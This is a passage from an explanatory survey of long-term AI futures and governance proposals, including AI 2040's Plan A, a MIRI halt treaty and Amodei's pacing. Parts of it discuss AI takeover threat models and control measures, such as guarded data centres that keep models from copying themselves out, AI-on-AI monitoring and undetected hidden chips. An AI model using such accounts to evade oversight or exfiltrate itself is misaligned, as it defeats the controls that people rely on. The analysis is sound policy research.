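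Scale is another reason. If value rises in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, since humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count. But on this view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-perfect future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. Many people would take this strange consequence as a good reason to think that value has a ceiling.

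MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most views with a ceiling are still hard to satisfy. For example, on one natural version with separate ceilings for good and bad things, a future falls short of being mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards bad things. A mostly great future is much easier to reach if the ceiling applies instead to the total good minus the total bad. They find this version implausible, though it may be closer to how most people think about a good future.

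### Whether people would find the target anyway

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers whether people might aim for the best future as engineers aimed for flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

People might come to agree on what is right. Many moral disagreements come from factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which superintelligent advisers could correct. But people with different starting points might still reach different conclusions, and small differences between their views could become large over time. Even if they agreed on what is right, they might not want to do it. Greater wealth may not make them much more generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or some 6 per cent of what their wealth might earn.

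Trade seems more promising, because it doesn't require agreement. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia close to home, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works less well when both groups want to use the whole universe in different ways. Trade also gives people a chance to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover handed over some galaxies. If anyone carried out such threats, the result could be worse than no trade.

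Trade also requires many people to have power. Suppose one person in a hundred cares about the welfare of digital minds. If ten people chosen at random ruled the world, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of them cared. With a thousand decision-makers, at least one almost certainly would, and could bargain for better treatment of digital minds. This is a reason to prefer a plural civilisation even to a fairly kind autocracy.

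MacAskill had thought that the future, if humanity survived, would be worth less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments moved him close to 10 per cent, and after more thought he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. The crucial number in his model has therefore risen at least fivefold because of arguments alone, and new arguments could change it again. If it rose to 50 per cent, perfecting the future would be worth 4 times as much as removing the danger, down from 36 times.

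### How long an outcome could last

The quality of the future matters much less if nothing people do now will last. Every empire so far has changed beyond recognition or fallen, because rulers die, their heirs want different things, rivals invade and new technology disrupts existing institutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could make lock-in possible for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

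In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how this could work. A world government writes a constitution and trains an AI to interpret and enforce it, as if Americans could still ask James Madison what he meant. The government puts the AI in charge of the police and the army, and stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

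Other technologies would help rulers stay in power. Rulers who did not age would never have to trust an heir, and they could design new citizens who approved of them. Even without a world government, star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely.

A regime would not need all this at the start. If it could secure ten years in power, it could use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. If its chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10 per cent in every period, the regime will eventually fall, but it still has a 35 per cent chance of lasting through the first ten periods, which add up to more than ten thousand years.

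There is strong evidence that people would try to lock in their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the evidence that people could lock in their values for millions of years is much weaker. Nobody has built an institution that could do this, and building one would require developers to fix an AI's goals far more precisely than they can today. The AI would also have to apply its constitution to situations its writers never imagined.

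MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. He expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. But people dispute whether civilisation resembles a roulette wheel. A regime that lasted only three hundred years would matter little on his timescale, but nobody alive at its beginning would live to see it end unless lifespans grew much longer.

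MacAskill questions whether even extinction would be a lasting outcome. If humans died out but other species survived, he thinks it more likely than not that one of them would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those guesses, human extinction would leave it empty only about a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then be worth perhaps a quarter as much as it seems, if the replacements were as good as we are.

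An AI that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. Calling that outcome a loss therefore requires judging which civilisation would be better, and people judge that in very different ways.

### Suffering, successors and people alive now

Suppose humanity settled ten billion planets with ten billion people on each, and only one person in a million lived in torment. That would still be 100 trillion people at any one time, hundreds of times as many as have ever lived. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for the danger of such an outcome, in which severe suffering on an astronomical scale vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They think superintelligence could either cause it or prevent it.

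How bad this civilisation would be depends on how much suffering counts. If a happy life is worth 1 and a miserable one −w, the total becomes negative once the share of miserable lives exceeds

1/(1 + w)

If a miserable life counts as much as a happy one, misery cancels out happiness when half of all lives are miserable. If misery counts ten times as much, the share falls to one life in eleven, and at a thousand times as much, to about one in a thousand. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, would give suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. He suspects that making good futures better is generally more important than preventing s-risks, though he is far from certain. Others think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On that view, settling the galaxy would be very dangerous even if nearly everyone there was happy.

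A view that counts only suffering would rank an empty universe as the best outcome, and most people would see this as a reason to reject the view. Even someone who held it could not be confident that human extinction would reduce suffering, because another species or an AI might take our place and care less about preventing it. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce s-risks without making extinction more likely, which people with very different values could support together.

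A second group denies that machines replacing humanity would be a loss. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres records. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main software. In 2014, Musk had hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader", according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he was still concerned about AI safety.

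The AI researcher Gary Marcus read the post as readiness to replace humans with machines, but Musk's position is less clear. In an interview released in December, he declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader. Ifeng's Chinese-language report *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) says he argued that people are civilisation's safety net because digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports that he also sided with "team human" and recalled that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for worrying about AI.

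The strongest argument for machine successors is that the value of a mind doesn't depend on its species. Parents don't usually think the world loses its value because their children will inherit it, and machines with rich and happy lives might be similar heirs. But nobody knows whether such machines would be conscious. If they weren't, they could fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes with nobody there to enjoy any of it. They might also be conscious and miserable. And if they took over by killing people, those people would still have lost their lives, however happy the machines were.

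In MacAskill's model, the value of survival depends on how much a civilisation of machines would be worth. If the whole 20 per cent danger comes from AI takeover, and a machine civilisation would be worth half as much as the human one, a takeover would leave a future worth 0.05 instead of nothing. Removing the danger would then add 0.01 to the expected value of the future instead of 0.02.

On the person-affecting view, by contrast, the number of happy lives in distant galaxies matters very little. Sotala and Gloor describe a related intuition, that helping a million people in pain is more important than creating ten million happy ones. Many people who share it still think it would be bad to create miserable people, so for them expansion has little benefit and could do serious harm. Extinction is still terrible on the person-affecting view if it kills people who are alive. Permanent autocracy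 would also be very bad, especially if medicine let its subjects live for centuries.

The table gives a typical ranking for each view, assuming that AI took over by force in the second outcome and that the autocracy is harsh but most people's lives are still worth living.

| View | Best | In between | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal, with great weight on happy lives | Plural expansion | Stable Earth, then autocracy | Extinction; AI without humans |
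| Priority to preventing suffering | Stable Earth with little suffering | Extinction; careful plural expansion | AI or an autocracy that spreads suffering through space |
| Machine successors are welcome | Plural expansion; AI without humans, if its minds flourish | Stable Earth, then autocracy | Extinction |
| Person-affecting | Stable Earth and plural expansion, about equally | Autocracy | Extinction; AI without humans |

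Permanent autocracy is not the best outcome on any of the four views in the table, and a cruel enough autocracy could be the worst on all of them. A stable civilisation on Earth is never the worst outcome. On the impersonal view, little is lost even if expansion into space is long delayed, provided that people remain free to expand later. MacAskill would aim for what he calls "viatopia" rather than directly for any particular ideal society. Viatopia is a society with little existential risk and many moral views, which could work out for itself where to go next.

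### Whether anyone can see that far ahead

All these rankings assume that a choice made now would change the distant future in a predictable way. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this assumption in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020). He admits that some very long-range predictions are easy. If you shine a laser pointer into the sky tonight, some of its light will still be travelling through space a billion years from now. But people need to predict effects that matter, and their record is poor. Political and economic experts have sometimes done little better than chance, and forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead that could be used to judge how accurate such forecasts are.

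His main concern is that our influence might fade. In a simplified version of his argument, an action raises the chance of some good condition, such as just government, by one percentage point. Each year there is then a chance r that an unrelated event wipes out the difference. On average, the action adds

0.01 ÷ r

years of the good condition. If r is one in a thousand, that is 10 years, and if r is one in a million, it is 10,000 years.

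Tarsney also compares a civilisation that stays on Earth and stops growing with one that spreads through space and grows with the cube of time. In the simplified version, the benefit is proportional to 1/r for the civilisation on Earth and to 1/r⁴ for the expanding one. If r is a thousand times smaller, the benefit for the expanding civilisation is a trillion times larger.

Nobody knows what r is. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that it is one in a thousand and gives a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. Even on Earth, the average benefit is then about 110 years, of which 100 come from the unlikely case. In the expanding civilisation, practically all the benefit comes from that case. Tarsney therefore reaches a mixed conclusion. The argument for putting the distant future first looks robust for people willing to act on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. For everyone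 else, it may depend on facts about the world that are plausible but far from obvious.

Lasting lock-in would answer part of this challenge by making r very small. But people would also have to know whether they were locking in something good. The founders of a world government might correctly predict that their constitution would last a million years and still be wrong about what the people living under it would need.

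Someone who doubts that kind of foresight could choose to improve life in the near term instead, which Baum and colleagues list as one reasonable response. They would still have strong reasons to prevent extinction and tyranny, since both would be disasters for people alive today. They would have no similar reason to hurry to distant galaxies, because nobody alive today needs them.

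## Comparing the plans on offer

Measures against one danger can make another worse. If governments let only a few trusted organisations build advanced AI, a careless start-up is less likely to cause a disaster, but those few organisations gain enormous power. Anyone planning for superintelligence therefore has to choose which danger to deal with first and how much to give up to reduce it.

### A slow climb to 2040

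Probably the most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, a scenario in which the United States follows the group's advice, called Plan A, while other countries act in their own interests. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The forecasters recommend this course but put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

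The two governments make a deal in 2029, each assuming that the other will cheat if it can. They begin by tracking AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new one to a licensed data centre. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the forecasters expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Each country then monitors the other's data centres, using equipment that would take engineers a year or two to get ready.

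Companies must also publish how they train their models, though conversations with customers stay private. Outsiders can then look for dangerous methods and hidden loyalties. Publication also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no single group has the only superhuman AIs. And companies gain less by racing to make discoveries they have to publish.

The governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts, and put billions of these AIs to work on alignment. The AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them. These safeguards let people use the AIs without fully trusting them.

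Around 2040, when researchers are very sure they have solved alignment, the governments give AI the final say over a few matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make policy, but the AI would refuse to fire missiles for somebody staging a coup. Nobody builds superintelligence until after this handover. In the story it comes almost immediately afterwards, though Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs asked for that long.

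The delay slows AI's abilities much more than it slows the economy. American output grows by more than 80 per cent a year from 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Countries agree to limit growth because small differences in growth rates compound. If America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America's economy would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Even the limited growth is extremely fast. If the world's energy use rose by 80 per cent a year, it would take less than eight years to reach a hundred times its present level, enough for waste heat to become a serious problem.

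Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade. Treaties break down. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and it expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms may eventually let somebody train a dangerous AI on one university's computers. Background risks such as nuclear war accumulate. Somebody may also be using the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors never found.

### Objections to Plan A

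A reader of AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing the deal and cheating with a secret project, because signing slows America down whether or not the project succeeds. A simple calculation supports the forecasters instead. If China hid 1.5 per cent of its chips and its legal stock then quadrupled every year, the fastest growth in production that the plan allows, the hidden chips would be about 0.0015 per cent of the total after five years. A secret project would therefore struggle to overtake the legal ones.

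The legal projects have agreed to stop at a ceiling, and a secret project could become dangerous just by going above it. It could also use all the research that the legal projects had to publish. The forecasters calculate that hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, which leaves little margin because the plan lasts about eleven years.

Better algorithms could shorten that time. In an online discussion that AI Futures Project began about the plan, one critic expected researchers to find and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He preferred to make spreading such knowledge a crime. The forecasters replied that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew the method, each could use it without the other finding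 out. Both replies seem right, but neither removes the danger the critic described.

A growing stock of chips also makes failure more dangerous. If the deal collapsed after several years, the world might have ten or a hundred times as many chips as at the start, and the new race would be much faster than the old one. The forecasters would therefore make sure that any data centre built after the deal could be destroyed. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's machines, or America could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack need not kill anyone. Both sides would be consenting to deterrence by sabotage, and it would have to work when they trusted each other least.

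Other readers called the plan a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* recounts a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley think only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary rules. Inspecting a few chip factories and enormous data centres is very different from watching people's homes, but the difference would shrink if dangerous AI came to need only a few machines.

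The politics may be the weakest part of Plan A. A reader of AI Futures Project's launch announcement noted that the story has American leaders accepting, by about 2028, that superintelligence is coming and that the answer must involve China. The reader asked why leaders who believed this would leave superintelligence to private companies. A government that took over the companies could make a deal more easily, but it would also concentrate the power that Plan A tries to spread. In one small sign of cooperation, the White House took steps during a Chinese state visit in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

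Kokotajlo estimates that there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carried out the plan. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives.

### Who would get the galaxies

A supplement to the plan considers how to divide up space. If people expected space to be divided by bargaining power, they would spend the crucial years trying to strengthen theirs instead of cooperating. The forecasters would therefore give a broad range of people claims to distant resources, which they could sell, perhaps after a waiting period. They also suggest reserving a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically, or releasing a tenth now, another in a century and another in a thousand years.

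In the story's epilogue, rich people buy up other people's galaxies, and the distribution of wealth before superintelligence becomes permanent. One critic compares this with Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. He would forbid people to sell their galaxies. The ban would prevent some useful trades, but people could hardly judge what a galaxy is worth in the first years after superintelligence, and a mistake could last as long as the property rights did.

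Somebody also has to enforce those rights. If one settlement conquered another galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. The supplement suggests that every probe carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that stops the new colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea and adds two duties, to prevent astronomical suffering and to stop any experiment that might destroy the universe. To do its job, the nightwatchman would have to remain stronger than everyone in its colony.

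Forethought acknowledge that this would lock in whatever rules people gave it. A flaw shared by every nightwatchman could also ruin all the colonies at once. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was flawed, and one lawless colony might be enough to destroy the rest. If a hundred designs each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one had such a flaw. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless people could guarantee that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

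### Stopping by treaty

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would stop AI development much earlier. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. It would also move AI chips into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until somebody could develop superintelligence safely, however long that took.

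A limit on computation would not be enough. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given performance by two-thirds each year, after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one 243 times as large today. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make cheating harder to detect. Such research is much harder to police than a data centre, because a few people can do some of it on a whiteboard.

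The researchers admit that the agreement would end the United States' technological lead and hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections might expose sensitive information. They also accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it. They still prefer it to a race, which they think would probably end in extinction.

AI Futures Project includes a halt of this kind as Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A. It would keep people further from dangerous AI and avoid a growing stock of chips that could fuel a later race. But hidden chips would remain the same share of the total, alignment researchers would have no expert-level AIs to help them, and voters would get no large dividend to make them want to keep the deal. The choice depends largely on how hard alignment is. Plan A could succeed if alignment needs a few years of work by a billion AI researchers, but only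 a halt would leave enough time if it needs ideas that no one will have for fifty years.

### Slowing down one company at a time

Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because it might let authoritarian states get ahead and would delay great benefits. But in September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer that safety work needed time to catch up. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

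The next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), makes more specific proposals. American law would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. After training a much better model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The wait is meant to stop AI from designing its successors faster than people can check them.

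Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. The main training run for its next model was due to start in November, but Anthropic put it off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could work on security and alignment first. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment and will try a 14-day waiting period.

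Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
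| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |

The first estimate comes from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2040*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because research continues in the meantime. Similarly, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that waiting periods lose much of their effect because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

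Amodei hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait after each model, gaining even one year would require waits of about 174 days. There is also a limit to how far America can slow down alone, since its companies, according to Amodei, are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, and would pause research immediately while trying to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused, he would have America proceed as slowly as it could without falling behind.

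Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the driver has to stop. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic's six-week training delay, which was meant for security and alignment work. Moving 100 people to that work may matter more than the delay itself. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains, with some justification, that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

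A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave a reason for Anthropic not to stop alone. Suppose the outcome is good 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only 60 per cent of the time if somebody else does. Anthropic would then make things worse by dropping out. But the head of every company can believe this about their own company, and then nobody stops. Only rules that bind all the companies would prevent this, so the proposed law matters more than the voluntary steps.

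### Going fast, or treating AI as normal

The investor Marc Andreessen makes the starkest case for speed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he says that letting people die by holding back AI that could have saved them is a form of murder. Supporters of speed also point to the record of past attempts to restrain technology. Even Alexander thinks preventing progress has usually been a terrible bet that led to avoidable poverty and death. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

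Rivalry with China is another reason to move quickly, though it is more a reason to stay ahead than to go as fast as possible. Anthropic argues that America can keep its lead by denying China advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. A larger lead could let America slow down safely.

Alexander replies to supporters of faster AI development that Plan A would make the economy grow faster than most of them expect, and might cure cancer by 2035. This is a good reply if AI is as powerful as he thinks, but Plan A would do little for someone who will die in 2032. Bostrom's advice to finish the system quickly and then pause might serve that person better, if the pause actually happened.

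The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an assumption behind both sides, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people must reorganise their work before they can make good use of it. Electricity did little for productivity until about forty years after Edison opened his first power station. They expect people to stay in control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Restricting AI to a few developers would concentrate power, so they would rather make society more resilient, for example by securing software and requiring companies to report accidents.

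Altman's admission that he underestimated economic inertia and Martin's complaint about testing without monitoring both fit this view. The view is weakest when applied to research inside AI companies. AI can help design better AI without hospitals or ministries changing how they work, so progress there could be very fast while the rest of the economy still looked normal.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Plan A would waste money on inspectors in every large data centre and needlessly delay useful products. If they are wrong and governments have prepared only for normal technology, there may be no time to negotiate anything better. Some measures make sense either way, including independent evaluators, better security and research on how to verify what chips are doing.

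| Plan | Danger it puts first | Main sacrifice | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Loss of control and concentrated power | Secrecy, and about ten years without superintelligence | Chips go missing or a country turns inspectors away |
| Halt by treaty | Loss of control | Most further progress in AI | Models below the limit keep getting much better |
| Amodei's pacing | Loss of control and misuse, while staying ahead of China | Some revenue and part of a company's lead | Rivals speed up, or waits end with known problems unsolved |
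| Going fast | Delay, and losing to China | Time to find mistakes | Worsening incidents, or nothing until it is too late |
| Normal technology | Misuse, accidents and inequality | The chance to stop in advance | AI improves itself faster than institutions can respond |

The plans differ in how much time these signs would leave to respond. A government can still look for missing chips after learning they are gone, but a company can't do anything about a misaligned AI if it learns of the misalignment from a takeover.

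### What can wait for superintelligence

No plan has to solve every problem before superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest leaving problems that can wait to aligned superintelligence, which could probably solve them much faster and better than people can now. People have to solve a problem first if it will do its damage before aligned superintelligence arrives, or if they would lose the chance to solve it by waiting. They may lose that chance because the damage is irreversible, or because somebody becomes powerful enough to block a solution.

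By this test, much of the work of preventing war cannot wait. The race to build superintelligence is a likely cause of war, and the country that is behind needs a guarantee from the other side while it can still enforce it. Governments also have to protect their command networks before AI can break into them. They can design a lasting peace later, as long as they don't give any one country the power to dictate it.

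Ecology is nearly the reverse. Cheap clean power, better crops and machines that remove carbon can mostly wait, although people will suffer from the warming in the meantime. But species need protection now, before they go extinct, and mirror bacteria should be banned now, because AI much weaker than superintelligence might help somebody make them. A limit on waste heat should also come early, before anyone owns the factories it would restrict.

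Rules about claims in space are more urgent than the journeys themselves, because a short head start could decide who ends up with most of Mercury. According to Forethought's podcast on launch dominance, such first-mover advantages could shape a grand bargain between America and China even if no space race happens. For example, America might offer a guaranteed share of space in return for limits on AI. But nobody needs to decide now how to divide up the galaxies. A temporary ban on large claims would keep that question open, whereas the scheme in *AI 2040* may settle too much too soon.

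The test works only if whoever controls the superintelligence wants the problem solved. A dictator with a perfectly aligned AI could leave every postponed problem unsolved, so preventing a seizure of power has to come before almost everything that people hope to postpone.

### Where people part ways

Supporters of these plans mostly want the same things. *Why They Disagree* (2025) looks for where their reasoning diverges, using what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk. The researchers used several language models to break each speaker's argument into a chain of premises. They sorted the premises into definitions, claims of fact, claims about cause and effect, and moral claims. They then compared the chains of people who reached opposite conclusions.

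On existential risk, the speakers differed mainly about cause and effect. Some thought careful engineers can make a complex system behave as intended, while others thought such a system will develop behaviour that nobody designed or foresaw. On jobs, they disagreed about whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. The researchers found little disagreement about moral values on either subject. They trace both disputes to different views of how far people can use reason to foresee and manage what they build.

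This matches the disputes between the plans fairly well. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, while MIRI expects any system built with current methods to acquire goals that nobody chose. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of electricity, which Kokotajlo thinks is a poor guide to machines that can do research.

However, podcast guests are a small and unusual group, and the language models may have missed premises the speakers didn't state. The finding is also about the size of the risks, and people who agree on that can still disagree about what to do, for example because they give different weight to future generations.
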